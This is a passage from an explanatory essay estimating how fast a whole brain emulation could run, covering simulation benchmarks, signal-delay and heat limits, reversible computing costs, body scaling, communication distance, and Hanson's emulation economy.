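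| One day | 100 days | 1 day | 63 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Six months | 50 years | 6 months | 8 days | 1.8 days |

At 1/100 of real time, a study of how an emulation learns over six months would take 50 years, which is longer than most research careers. Checking that an emulated person's character stays stable over the same period would take just as long.

Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, give a speedup of 100 as the goal for research on the microcircuit. They point out that speed determines how many experiments a researcher can do in a day, and that running many simulations side by side often doesn't help, because each result suggests what to try next. *Syn2Logic* (2026) describes simulation speed as one of four grand challenges in understanding the brain. Its circuits for the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* ran 392 to 143,971 times faster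 than existing simulators, but this doesn't show how their speed compares with the living worm's.

Learning is also harder to simulate than the benchmark suggests. Senk and colleagues expect the microcircuit to run more slowly once its synapses can change strength. They write that even the best current simulators can't be used to study such changes in larger models. One such model, which covers 32 visual areas of the macaque brain, runs far slower than real time even when its synapses don't change.

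Ordinary hardware may not reach the goal even for the microcircuit. The GPU program GeNN starts four routines in every 0.1 ms step, and each start takes at least 2.5 microseconds. This total of at least ten microseconds per step limits GeNN to about ten times real-time speed. Senk and colleagues think conventional processors will struggle to exceed that without much better algorithms. They consider a hundredfold speedup plausible for specialised machines like SpiNNaker and the FPGA systems, if engineers rebuild them with smaller transistors and fast enough communication.

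## How fast an emulation could run in principle

The distance that signals have to travel and the heat that the machine gives off limit an emulation's speed more tightly than the switching speed of its transistors does. People who discuss emulation in general terms often assume speedups of thousands or millions, far above the hundredfold that modellers want for the cortical microcircuit. They usually start from the time that one operation takes. A transistor can switch billions of times per second, while a neuron fires at most a few hundred times, so on that measure alone electronics might run a brain's computation enormously faster.

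### Transistors and neurons

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. They suppose that reproducing one neural spike takes 1,000 transistor operations, or one microsecond at a billion operations per second. A fast neuron fires 100 times per second, or once every 10 ms, so a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a human.

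Their online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, explains that the 1,000 operations happen one after another. Any number of transistors can work side by side without slowing the machine down. The machine's speed depends on serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations that must each wait for the one before. Yudkowsky and Soares consider 1,000 generous, because biology tends to do many things at once rather than in long sequences.

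They note that the figure covers passing on the information in a spike, but not working out whether the neuron should fire. They know of no consensus on how many transistors that takes, though they would be surprised if the shortest possible chain were much longer than 1,000. The supplement is about how fast a machine could do "the abstract work of human-style thinking", which might allow shortcuts that an emulation can't take. They don't offer the figure as an estimate for simulating a neuron in biological detail.

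For an emulation, the interval to compare is the time step, not the time between spikes. The example model goes through 100 steps in the 10 ms between spikes, and each step depends on the last. If every step needed a chain of 1,000 operations at one nanosecond each, it would take a microsecond to compute 0.1 ms of biological time, for a speedup of 100 instead of 10,000. A speedup of 10,000 would leave 10 nanoseconds per step, enough for only ten operations in a row.

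The five-compartment neuron gives a rough idea of how long the real chain of operations is. It needs 345 arithmetic operations per step, or 69 per compartment. If separate circuits handled the compartments in parallel and each completed one operation per nanosecond, a step would take 69 nanoseconds and the speedup would be about 1,450. The speedup would be higher if some of the 69 operations ran at the same time, though delivering spikes would add time and reduce it.

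### Clock speed and the time a whole calculation takes

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), Ege Erdil had already objected to comparing clock rates with firing rates. His example is the A100, a graphics processor whose clock ticks 1.41 billion times per second. Reading from the nearest cache takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next takes 200 to 350. Including start-up delays, even the smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of neural networks, takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. One large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.

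A language model has to do many multiplications in sequence. Erdil calculates that a model with 100 layers and two multiplications per layer would take 20 ms for each token, or word fragment, which is 50 tokens per second. The same delays would restrict an emulation even more. If each 0.1 ms step needed one multiplication of the smallest kind, the emulation could run at most 22 times faster than real time. If each step needed one multiplication of the efficient kind, the emulation would run in real time at best.

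Erdil concludes that total arithmetic per second is a better measure of cognitive capability than clock speed. He puts the brain at about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the same as an H100, though the brain uses 20 W and the H100 700 W. But total arithmetic is the same for one emulation at S = 10 and ten copies at S = 1, so it doesn't measure speed of thought.

The delays that Erdil describes also depend on the chip's design. In a reply to the post, an AI hardware engineer said that a machine could have a separate multiplying circuit for every connection in the network, so that no circuit had to fetch data from memory. By his count, an H100 has about 564,000 multiplying circuits, so a language model with 175 billion connections would need the silicon of 310,000 H100s. He estimated that this hardware could run one to two million times faster than the brain. At the same density, the 170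 trillion synapses in the example would need the silicon of about 300 million H100s.

Erdil answered that a machine with 10^15 multiplying circuits would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, so a single clock for the whole machine could tick only about 300,000 times per second. The engineer pointed out that the chips in a large machine don't share one clock. Each chip can keep its own fast clock and wait a few more ticks for messages from far away, though the messages take just as long to arrive.

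The transistor argument still supports a weaker claim than the 10,000-fold figure. Transistors are fast enough for speedups of at least hundreds of times, and probably thousands, if designers build circuits around the model and keep data near the circuits that use it. Whether a machine could reach those speeds depends on how large and how hot it would be.

### Signal speed and the size of the machine

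In *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates the maximum speedup if signal delay is the limiting factor. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second. Signals on circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, or 150 million metres per second. This is about one million to 300 million times faster, and Hanson uses that ratio as his estimate.

These figures assume a machine the size of a brain. If the machine is k times wider but keeps the brain's layout, every signal has k times as far to go, and the maximum speedup is

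S = v_machine / (k × v_fibre)

The fastest fibres set the limit, because the emulation has to deliver their signals on time too. They conduct at 120 metres per second, which limits a brain-sized machine to 1.25 million times biological speed. The figure of 300 million would apply only if every fibre were as slow as the slowest.

A machine that doesn't keep the brain's layout needs a different calculation. If a signal with biological delay d may have to cross the full width L of the machine at speed v, then

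S ≤ d × v / L

The table gives both limits. The last column is based on an assumed brain length of 15 cm, which signals in the fastest fibres cross in 1.25 ms.

| Width of machine | Any layout, 0.1 ms delay | Any layout, 1 ms delay | Brain's layout, fastest fibres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 100,000 | 1 million | 1.25 million |
| 1 m | 15,000 | 150,000 | 190,000 |
| 10 m | 1,500 | 15,000 | 19,000 |
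| 100 m | 150 | 1,500 | 1,900 |
| 1 km | 15 | 150 | 190 |

At any given width, keeping the brain's layout raises the limit to more than ten times the value in the 0.1 ms column, because the signals with the shortest delays then travel only a short distance.

These limits assume good wiring and instantaneous switching. Frank and Knight (1997), in *Ultimate Theoretical Models of Nanocomputers*, also put the speed of signals in wires at about half the speed of light, but note that the delay along an ordinary wire grows with the square of its length unless amplifiers along it regenerate the signal. Present networks are much slower than the limit over short distances. A message takes 1.07 microseconds to travel between neighbouring LineShine nodes, and a signal at half the speed of light would travel 160 metres in that time.

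Quantum mechanics also sets a limit, but a much looser one. Frank and Knight calculate that an electron with one electronvolt of energy, typical of ordinary electronics, can change state at most about once per femtosecond. At that rate, a 0.1 ms step that required a chain of 1,000 changes could be computed in a trillionth of a second, 100 million times faster than real time.

### Heat in ordinary hardware

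If the energy per operation is fixed, an emulation running at speedup S uses S times its real-time power, P₁. The 2026 memo's fleet of 20,000 H100s draws 14 MW at 700 W per chip. Memory traffic would probably keep that fleet somewhat below real time, so 14 MW is an optimistic estimate of P₁ on present hardware. At the same efficiency, a speedup of 1,000 would take 14 GW.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, combined trends in energy efficiency with 100,000 random scenarios for when emulation might arrive and how much detail it would need. Running one emulation in real time took far more energy than a living brain uses in most scenarios, and more than the world's electricity production in some. In others, emulation arrived late enough for efficient hardware to run it on very little power.

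There is plenty of room for improvement. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature this comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. By the reasoning in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, adding two 32-bit numbers and throwing away the originals erases 32 bits. If every operation in the event-driven example did the same, the minimum power in real time would be

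3.2 × 10^17 × 32 × 2.9 × 10^-21 ≈ 0.03 W

The fleet uses nearly 500 million times as much. This is broadly in line with *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020), which states that conventional computers use about 100 million times the minimum energy per bit to be reliable and fast.

How close conventional hardware could come to the minimum energy is disputed. Jacob Cannell argues that storing a bit reliably takes up to about 50 times the minimum, and that sending signals along wires takes still more. He therefore considers the brain close to the limit for conventional computers. *The Brain is Not Close*, which criticises his work, counters that a machine could recover most of the energy that represents a bit, and that physics sets no minimum energy for moving one. Cannell replies that he meant only conventional computers, none of which recovers this energy. Even his factor of 50 would raise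 the example's minimum to only 1.5 W, before counting the wires.

### Computing without erasing

Reversible computers avoid Landauer's minimum by using only steps that they can undo. After computing a result, such a machine can copy it and then run the calculation backwards, which returns its working memory to the starting state without erasing anything. Charles Bennett proved in the 1970s that a computer restricted to reversible steps can still run any program.

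Ordinary transistors can work this way if the circuit charges and discharges its wires gradually and recovers the charge. Engineers call this adiabatic operation, and it saves more energy the more slowly it happens. In Frank and Knight's model, the heat from each operation is inversely proportional to the time it takes. A device running at frequency f does f operations per second, each producing heat in proportion to f, so its power is proportional to f².

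*A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (2022) proves that any computer exchanging heat with its surroundings must give off some heat, even if it never erases a bit.

Reversible hardware is still at an early stage. In August 2025, Vaire's reversible test chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip on the same calculation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Reversible circuits also need extra wires and steps to undo their work. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a program for designing reversible circuits, recommends them for highly repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy. Brain emulation fits that description because it updates billions of neurons with the same equations.

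A neuron model is not itself reversible, however. A leak brings different voltages closer together, and once rounding makes them equal, the program can't recover the starting voltage. General methods for making such a program reversible can make it run very slowly. Frank and Knight calculate that one of Bennett's methods, set to use a reasonable amount of memory, would turn a one-minute calculation into one lasting about a year.

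A purpose-built program could do much better by undoing its intermediate arithmetic and erasing only the information that the model loses. If each of a neuron's 20 stored values lost one bit per step, the whole brain would lose 1.7 × 10^16 bits per biological second. Erasing them would take about 50 microwatts in real time, or about 50 W at a million times real time. In practice, the heat from adiabatic operation and the extra circuitry would matter far more than this unavoidable erasure.

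### The cheapest speed for reversible hardware

Since slow reversible devices save energy but do less work, an owner has to decide how fast to run them. Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, derives the cheapest speed. Let N be the number of processors, s the speed of each, p the hourly cost of one processor, and q the price of energy and cooling for one processor at s = 1. The hourly output and cost are

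V = N × s

C = p × N + q × N × s²

Dividing the second by the first gives the cost of each unit of computing:

C / V = p / s + q × s

Running faster spreads the cost of the hardware over more work but makes each operation use more energy. The cost is lowest where its slope is zero, at −p/s² + q = 0, or

s* = √(p / q)

At that speed, energy and cooling cost q × s*² = p per processor, the same as the hardware, so the owner spends half the budget on each. If the price of energy quadruples, the owner does best to halve the speed and use twice as many processors.

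At x times the cheapest speed, each unit of computing costs (x + 1/x) / 2 times the minimum:

| Device speed relative to the cheapest | Cost per unit of computing |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 5.05 |
| 100 | 50 |

Running devices slightly faster or slower than their most economical speed adds little cost, but running them 100 times too fast makes everything 50 times more expensive. The cheapest way to speed up an emulation is therefore to start by adding processors without making each one faster. The cost of a subjective hour then stays constant, as long as the work divides well among the processors. Eventually the machine becomes so large that signals take too long to cross it. Going any faster then requires a smaller machine with faster devices, which costs more per subjective hour.

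Spending today is far from evenly split between hardware and electricity. An H100 costs $2 an hour to rent and uses 7 cents of electricity in that time, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the H100 were a reversible device and the rent included electricity, its owner would do better to run it about five times faster. Hanson expected conventional chips to reach Landauer's minimum, and reversible designs to take over, around 2035. In Sandberg's scenarios, efficiency starts to approach that minimum only after 2050.

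### Heat and distance together

Heat and signal delay pull a design in opposite directions. A larger machine has more surface from which to release heat, but its signals have farther to go. A sphere of radius R makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Suppose its surface can release F watts per square metre. Then heat requires

S ≤ 4πR² × F / P₁

and a signal that has to cross the diameter within delay d requires

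S ≤ d × v / (2R)

The first limit rises with R and the second falls, so the fastest machine has the radius at which they are equal:

R³ = d × v × P₁ / (8π × F)

These examples assume that F is 1 MW per square metre, which is the 100 W per square centimetre that Frank and Knight give for ordinary chip cooling, and that the delay is 1 ms. If an emulation could run in real time on 20 W, like a brain, the best radius would be 0.49 metres, the speedup about 150,000, and the power 3 MW. If it needs 14 MW in real time, the best radius is 44 metres, the speedup is about 1,700, and the power is 24 GW, roughly the output of 24 large nuclear reactors.

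Substituting the best radius back into either limit gives

S_max = (d × v / 2)^(2/3) × (4π × F / P₁)^(1/3)

Because of the cube root, making the emulation 1,000 times more energy-efficient, or cooling the surface 1,000 times better, raises the maximum speed only tenfold. A shorter delay lowers the maximum speed, as the table shows.

| Power in real time | Cooling per square metre | Maximum speedup, 1 ms delay | Maximum speedup, 0.1 ms delay |
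|---|---|---|---|
| 20 W | 1 MW | 150,000 | 33,000 |
| 20 W | 100 MW | 710,000 | 150,000 |
| 14 MW | 1 MW | 1,700 | 370 |
| 14 MW | 100 MW | 8,000 | 1,700 |

The rows with better cooling are based on a design by the engineer Eric Drexler, which Frank and Knight cite. It would pump coolant through branching channels to remove 10 kW of heat per square centimetre from a slab up to 1 cm thick. Nobody has shown that it could cool a sphere many metres wide.

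These limits assume that the hardware fits inside the sphere, which it probably would at a radius of 44 metres. A speedup of 1,700 would take about 34 million H100s, and each could have 10 litres for itself, its wiring and its cooling. At a speedup of 8,000, the better-cooled sphere would be so much smaller that each chip would have only 22 cubic centimetres.

The 20 W machine would need much denser hardware. With a radius of 0.49 metres, it would have a volume of half a cubic metre, enough for about 400 human brains, but it would do the work of 150,000. It would therefore have to do about 380 times as much processing per litre as a brain while using no more energy per operation. This would be difficult for reversible hardware, because doing more work in each litre means running the devices faster.

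Suppose reversible hardware could run an emulation in real time on 20 W, the same power as the brain, and in 1.25 litres, with its devices running at their cheapest speed. Adding more of this hardware at the same device speed would raise the speedup to about 34,000, in a sphere 2.2 metres in radius. Signals would take too long to cross anything larger. Going faster would require a smaller sphere with faster devices, until heat limited the speedup to about 65,000 at a radius of 1.15 metres. The devices would then be running at 13 times their cheapest speed, and each subjective hour would cost more than six times as much.

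Earley's general rule is that the maximum rate of computing in a large machine grows with its surface area A if the hardware is irreversible, and with √(A × V), where V is its volume, if the hardware is reversible. Reversible hardware can therefore use some of its interior, but cannot run all of it at full speed.

The sphere calculation also assumes that any two parts may need to exchange a signal within the same delay. A machine that kept neighbouring parts close together could run faster. For a cube of N × N × N elements that interact only with their neighbours, Frank and Knight show that spreading out the processors lets each step take time proportional to N^(1/3), or N^(1/4) with reversible hardware. A brain also has long fibres, so designers couldn't spread out an emulation's processors as freely.

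### Moving heat out from the inside

The surface limit doesn't account for moving heat from the interior to the surface. The half-metre sphere would produce about 6 kW per litre. Even if it were solid copper, an excellent conductor, its centre would be about 600 degrees hotter than its surface. Any machine of this kind would therefore need coolant running through it.

With coolant flowing through its interior, the sphere could release more than 1 MW per square metre of surface. Water that enters at one metre per second and leaves 80 degrees warmer carries away about 335 MW per square metre of inlet. If inlets took up a tenth of the surface, the sphere could release 33 MW per square metre, and both maximum speeds would rise about threefold, to roughly 490,000 and 5,500.

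Hanson describes cooling systems in which large pipes split into smaller ones until coolant reaches every part of the machine. If each litre produces the same amount of heat, the share of the volume taken up by pipes grows only with the logarithm of the total volume, so each doubling in size adds the same amount to that share. He applies this to whole cities of computers, where pipes carrying water or air might take up about half the space.

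With such a network, the limit depends on how much heat the pipes can remove from each litre. If they could remove 1 kW per litre from the machine that uses 14 MW in real time, the best radius would fall from 44 metres to 22, and the maximum speedup would roughly double to 3,400. Each chip would have 0.7 litres of space. Internal cooling makes a large machine more compact but doesn't reduce its electricity bill, and at that speed the emulation would use 47 GW.

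### Hanson's claim about cost

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson writes that the cost of running an emulation is probably proportional to its speed up to at least a million times human speed, and down to at least a millionth. A subjective hour would then cost about the same throughout that range. He calls the upper end the "top cheap" speed, the highest at which doubling the speed only about doubles the cost per hour of real time.

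Hanson's main argument for a million-fold speedup is similar to the transistor argument. According to *Scales*, neurons usually take at least 20 ms to react, while the fastest known circuits can switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a parallel program could use the time of 10,000 switches to work out whether a neuron fires, it would take 15 nanoseconds, about 1.3 million times faster than the neuron. Hanson adds that the top cheap speed could be lower if energy and cooling are expensive.

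The 20 ms reaction time makes the result look better than it would be for the example model, which must run 200 steps to simulate 20 ms. If each step took 15 nanoseconds, the speedup would be about 6,700. A speedup of a million with 0.1 ms steps would leave 0.1 nanoseconds per step, enough time for the fastest circuits to switch about 67 times. Hanson's estimate therefore depends on either a much simpler neuron model or a way to take much longer steps without losing accuracy.

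Distance also limits speed. With a delay of 1 ms, a machine running at a million times real time can be only 15 cm wide. It would have to hold 2.7 petabytes of synapse data in less than two litres, or about 1.5 terabytes per cubic centimetre, in memory that it could read within a nanosecond. For the cost to stay proportional to speed, the processors that do the work of one real-time emulation would have to fit into less than two cubic millimetres.

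Heat is just as tight a limit. A sphere 15 cm across can release about 71 kW at 1 MW per square metre. At a million times real time, that allows at most 0.07 W for each real-time emulation's worth of work, only about twice the Landauer minimum for the event-driven example. Drexler's cooling raises the allowance to 7 W, about a third of what a brain uses. Even if distance were no obstacle, present hardware would need 14 terawatts to reach that speed, roughly four times the world's electricity production.

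A million times human speed is therefore not a safe lower estimate of the top cheap speed. That speed might be possible with hardware that is extremely compact, uses less energy than a brain and has cooling that nobody has built at this scale. Reversible hardware with brain-like power and volume would keep cost proportional to speed up to about 34,000 times human speed. Existing machines stop scaling well at far lower speeds because of communication delays, which better engineering could reduce.

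At the lower end of the range, an emulation's cost is no longer proportional to its speed because of the cost of storage. At the memo's prices, with 2 petabytes on purchased disks, an emulation running at a millionth of human speed would cost 12 to 58 times as much as proportional pricing implies.

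## Bodies, surroundings and conversation at other speeds

An emulation's speed also has to suit whatever it sees, handles and talks to. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) predicts that an emulation with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide. That prediction may be too strong, since people who can barely move or feel their bodies usually stay sane, though most of them can still see and hear. He also thinks an emulation could write novels or do mathematics with very crude fingers and eyes or ears.

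### Deadlines set by the physical world

Engineers call a task hard real-time if a late result counts as a failure. Kurth and colleagues include robotics among the uses that need real time, but they don't say how late a single command could safely be.

A standing robot behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum. Once it starts to tip, its lean grows about 2.7-fold every √(h/g) seconds, where h is the height of its centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With h at 1 metre, that is 0.32 seconds. A 20 ms stall lets the lean grow by 6% and a 100 ms stall by 37%. After a one-second stall, the lean would be 23 times as large, so the robot would probably have fallen.

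To catch up after a stall, the machine needs spare speed. If an emulation has to keep pace at S and the hardware can run it at up to S_max, a stall of D seconds takes this long to make up:

recovery time = D / (S_max / S − 1)

A machine that can run at 1.5 times real time, like the one Kurth and colleagues used for their small patch of cortex, would recover from a 10 ms stall in 20 ms. At 1.05 times real time, recovery would take 200 ms. A machine that could only just reach real time would never catch up.

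Cameras, motors and network links add delays, but running the emulation slightly faster than real time can compensate for them. If a person takes 200 ms to react, an emulation at S = 2 takes 100 ms, which leaves 100 ms for the equipment. The emulated person would then see everything happen at half its usual speed.

A slow emulation has no such remedy. At 1/65 of real time, the best speed measured for a network of 86 billion neurons, a 200 ms reaction takes 13 seconds. An emulation that slow could exchange letters with people, but it would react too late to keep a robot from falling over.

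### Simulated bodies and surroundings

Simulated surroundings avoid these deadlines because they can pause until the brain model catches up. Researchers already connect small brain models to simulated bodies. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, simulations of the roundworm *C. elegans* that combine neurons, body mechanics and surroundings reproduce basic behaviours. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* describes MuJoCo, a widely used program that simulates skeletons, muscles and tendons. A GPU version has made it practical to train virtual animals with whole bodies.

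A human body model may have to supply hormones as well as mechanics, because hormones can change how neural circuits behave, as Sandberg and Bostrom note in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). Some of this chemistry is slow enough to simulate in much longer time steps than the neurons need.

The body and surroundings have to run at the same S as the brain, so their computing per second also rises in proportion to S, and their share of the total stays the same at every speed. No published estimate of that share was found, but a rough calculation suggests that it would be small for the example model. The brain model needs at least 34,000 GPUs to run in real time. If one more GPU could simulate a body and draw a scene of video-game quality for one viewer, it would add about 0.003%. Even if the body and surroundings took 100 GPUs, they would add about 0.3%.

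If the brain model were cheaper, its surroundings would make up more of the total cost. In 1994 Hanson assumed that a brain needs 10^15 instructions per second, roughly what 15 H100s provide. One more GPU for the surroundings would then add 7% to the cost, and 100 would cost several times as much as the brain. He was therefore cautious about virtual reality, expecting emulations to withdraw into it if it wasn't too expensive. In *The Age of Em*, he expected most of them to both work and relax there.

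Simulating people can take much more computing than simulating surroundings. A convincing companion might need its own brain model, which would double the computing required. Hanson expects intelligent background characters to be too expensive in most cases, so an emulation that wanted company would have to meet other emulations.

Simulated surroundings must also keep up with the emulation's subjective time. A display that refreshes 60 times per subjective second has to produce 60,000 images per wall-clock second at S = 1,000, or one every 17 microseconds. Starting a single routine on a GPU takes at least 2.5 microseconds, so at most six can be started in a row for each image. The brain model's own deadline is still much tighter.

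Emulations that share a simulated room also need to run at the same speed. If one runs at S = 10 and another at S = 100, a ball thrown between them can move at a natural speed for only one of them.

### Why a faster mind suits a smaller body

For work in the physical world, Hanson matches faster minds with smaller bodies. A limb has a natural period at which it swings back and forth with little effort. He argues that a brain that reacts much more slowly than this can't control the limb well, while one that reacts much faster gains little because the limb can't keep up.

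A limb held by springy muscles and tendons has a period proportional to √(m/k), where m is its mass and k its stiffness. If every dimension shrinks by a factor of n and the materials stay the same, mass falls by n³ and stiffness by n. The period therefore falls by

√(n³ / n) = n

A body n times smaller moves n times faster, so a mind running S times faster than a human's suits a body 1/S of normal height. For a person 1.7 metres tall, that means 17 cm at S = 10 and 1.7 mm at S = 1,000, close to Hanson's figure of one millimetre. At S = 1,000,000, the body would be the size of a bacterium.

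The calculation doesn't work for a limb that swings under gravity. A pendulum's period is proportional to the square root of its length, so making it 1,000 times faster means making it a million times shorter. A walking leg swings partly like a pendulum, and Gilden (2025), in *Allometries in Body Energetics*, uses pendulum physics to work out how walking changes with body size. A pendulum as long as a human leg, 0.9 metres, takes 1.9 seconds to swing back and forth. One of 0.9 mm takes 0.06 seconds, which is a minute of subjective time at S = 1,000. A tiny body would have to drive its legs forward instead of letting gravity swing them.

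Gravity seems weaker to such a body for the same reason. A person who topples from standing height expects to hit the ground in about half a second, but the 1.7 mm body would take about 19 subjective seconds to fall its own height. Wind seems stronger, because its force depends on the body's surface area while weight depends on volume. Relative to the body's weight, the wind pushes about 1,000 times harder.

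Real animals don't follow Hanson's rule. *Scaling Laws and the Speed of Animals*, a blog post about research on creatures from bacteria to whales, reports that the time an animal takes to move its own length hardly depends on its mass. By Hanson's rule, a body 1,000 times shorter should take a thousandth of the time. Power may be part of the reason. Under his rule, each stride takes the same energy per kilogram at any size, but the smaller body takes 1,000 strides in the time the larger one takes a single stride, so its muscles need 1,000 times as much power per kilogram. The rule describes what springy materials would allow, and engineers would still have to build motors powerful enough to move a body that fast.

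### Fitting the brain into the body

Hanson's 1994 example is a body 7 mm tall, with the brain inside its skull, that moves about 260 times faster than a human one. He assumes mechanical computers built from molecular parts, which Eric Drexler proposed, and puts the brain's power at 16 W. With a surface of only about 27 square millimetres, the body would have to reach about 1,500 °C to lose that heat by radiation alone. Hanson therefore compares these emulations to Tinkerbell and suggests that they might live underwater.

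The example model would make this much harder. Even with event-driven updating, it needs about 320 times as many operations as Hanson assumed, which would take 5 kW at the same energy per operation. Its 2.7 petabytes would have to fit into 0.07 cubic millimetres, leaving about 3 cubic nanometres per bit. A 1.7 mm body would have room for only about ten atoms per bit, even if the atoms were packed as tightly as in diamond and the processors took no space, so it couldn't realistically contain its own brain.

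Its eyesight would be poor too. Light spreads out as it passes through a small opening, so an eye with a pupil scaled to the 7 mm body couldn't distinguish details less than about 2.6 degrees apart, or about five times the width of the full Moon.

Hanson suggests keeping the brain elsewhere and controlling the body remotely. This also allows larger bodies, because the acceptable delay depends on how fast the body moves. If a human-sized robot needs a new command every 0.1 seconds, an emulation at S = 1,000 has 100 subjective seconds to choose each one. It could control ten such robots in turn, spending ten subjective seconds on each. It still couldn't make them move 1,000 times faster, because a hand that normally moves at 2 metres per second would have to reach 2 kilometres per second, and a steel arm swinging at that speed would break apart.

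### How far apart two emulations can talk

Conversation has a distance limit because replies take time to travel. Hanson's rule is that emulations can meet comfortably in virtual reality if the signal delay is shorter than their reaction time. He puts the greatest distance at 15 km for emulations running at 1,000 times human speed. The figure follows from a human reaction time of 0.1 seconds, which at S = 1,000 lasts 0.1 ms of wall-clock time. Light travels 30 km in that time, enough to go 15 km and back. In general,

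r = c × t / (2S)

where r is the greatest distance, c the speed of light and t the reaction time. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, which shortens the distance. The last column of the table shows how long a signal through fibre would seem to take from London to New York and back, a distance of about 5,600 km each way.

| Speedup | Greatest distance at light speed | Greatest distance through fibre | London to New York and back, in subjective time |
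|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | 0.6 seconds |
| 1,000 | 15 km | 10 km | 56 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 15 m | 10 m | 15.5 hours |

At S = 1 the limit is 15,000 km, so people at ordinary speed can talk across most of the Earth. The limit isn't sharp, because people can get used to longer delays. A phone call through a high-orbit satellite has a round trip of about half a second, and emulations that accepted the same apparent delay could talk across 75 km at S = 1,000. Network equipment can also add more delay than distance does. At a million times human speed, a single hop between LineShine nodes would seem to take about a second, even between adjacent nodes.

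The same limit applies when an emulation moves around a shared virtual world. Hanson points out that an emulation will react late to events around its virtual body if that body goes too far from the computer running its brain.

Talking to a human would be slow for a fast emulation at any distance. Someone speaking 150 words per minute says one word every 0.4 seconds, or one every 6.7 subjective minutes at S = 1,000. A 150 Hz voice would be too low to hear directly, because it would seem to vibrate about once every seven seconds. The emulation would do better to record a whole sentence and play it back 1,000 times faster.

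### How slow the outside world looks

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) imagines an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed while a human friend drops a teacup. The cup takes "several hours" to reach the carpet, and the emulation has time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. Milan quotes the passage in *On the potential of superfast minds*. But a cup falls one metre in 0.45 seconds, which would seem like only 75 minutes to the emulation. For the fall to seem to last three hours, the cup would have to drop nearly six metres.

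*Do Smaller Animals Have Faster Subjective Experiences?* quotes a similar scene at 1,000 times human speed, in which an emulation finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails while a coffee mug falls. The fall would seem to the emulation to last about seven minutes. The table gives the subjective length of three events at different speeds.

| Speedup | Cup falls one metre | One word of human speech | One-hour wait for a human reply |
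|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 seconds | 4 seconds | 10 hours |
| 100 | 45 seconds | 40 seconds | 4.2 days |
| 1,000 | 7.5 minutes | 6.7 minutes | 42 days |
| 10,000 | 75 minutes | 67 minutes | 1.1 years |
| 1,000,000 | 5.2 days | 4.6 days | 114 years |

If the length of an experience matters morally, the passage about the mug also raises the question of whether to measure it in wall-clock or subjective time. One wall-clock minute of pain at S = 1,000 would feel like almost 17 hours.

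The world would look darker as well as slower. A camera that supplies 1,000 times as many images per second has a thousandth of the time to gather light for each one. Without a more sensitive camera, a sunlit street would look like a dim corridor, and a well-lit office would look moonlit.

Ordinary computers would seem slow too. An emulation at S = 1,000 would wait about 17 subjective hours for a program that takes a minute to run. Hanson therefore expects fast emulations to get less value from computers than people do, but still to use them a great deal.

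An emulation can pause until the reply arrives, so it experiences none of the wait. Pausing is also far cheaper. At the 2026 memo's prices, staying awake at S = 10 through a one-hour wait would cost $400,000 if cost rises in proportion to speed, compared with $96 for storage.

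## What speed changes in an economy of emulations

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes a competitive, lightly regulated economy in which emulations do nearly all the work and copies of about 1,000 people earn most of the wages. He assumes that the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed. An hour of subjective thought would then cost the same at any speed, so an employer could choose whatever speed suits the job.

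### What makes a speed worth having

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson lists what would affect the choice of speed. Long projects are the clearest reason to run fast. Suppose the economy doubles every month, and a design takes five subjective years of reasoning that can't be divided among several people. At S = 1, the economy would double 60 times before the design was ready. At S = 1,000, the work would take less than two days. Two teams racing each other would have the same reason to run fast.

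Speed also helps in negotiations, because the faster side can think longer between sentences. Much of this gain comes at the other side's expense, so both might pay for speed and end up no better off. Hanson includes "overly fast ems" in his list of likely market failures.

Coordination is a third reason. If two tasks have to fit together closely, an employer can assign them to two emulations who talk from time to time, or to one emulation running twice as fast. The single worker will probably be less skilled at one of the tasks and will lose time switching between them, but won't have to explain anything to a colleague. Hanson thinks using a single worker would be especially tempting for large software projects, where one very fast emulation could write every part.

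Workers might also run fast when off duty. At S = 720, an emulation could take a whole day off and be back in two minutes.

Other considerations favour a particular speed rather than the highest. An emulation piloting a supertanker, for example, can run slower than one piloting a small robot. Emulations that often talk to each other need similar speeds, and any that talk mostly to humans should run at roughly human speed.

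### The 1,000-fold norm, speed classes and cities

Hanson expects most emulations to run at around 1,000 times human speed, give or take a factor of four. One reason is that, in an economy that doubles every month, he expects the jobs of slower emulations to change before their careers are over. At 1,000 times human speed, a month lasts 83 subjective years, so a worker could complete a whole career in the time the economy takes to double once.

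The norm therefore depends on how fast the economy grows. To fit a career of 100 subjective years into one doubling, an emulation needs a speedup of

S = 100 years / doubling time

This gives 1,200 for a doubling time of one month, but only 100 for a doubling time of a year.

The other reason is the size of cities. At S = 1,000, emulations can converse comfortably up to 15 km apart, which covers most of a large city. At much higher speeds, they could no longer converse comfortably with emulations in some parts of the city. Hanson expects typical speeds to rise early on and then slowly fall as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them.

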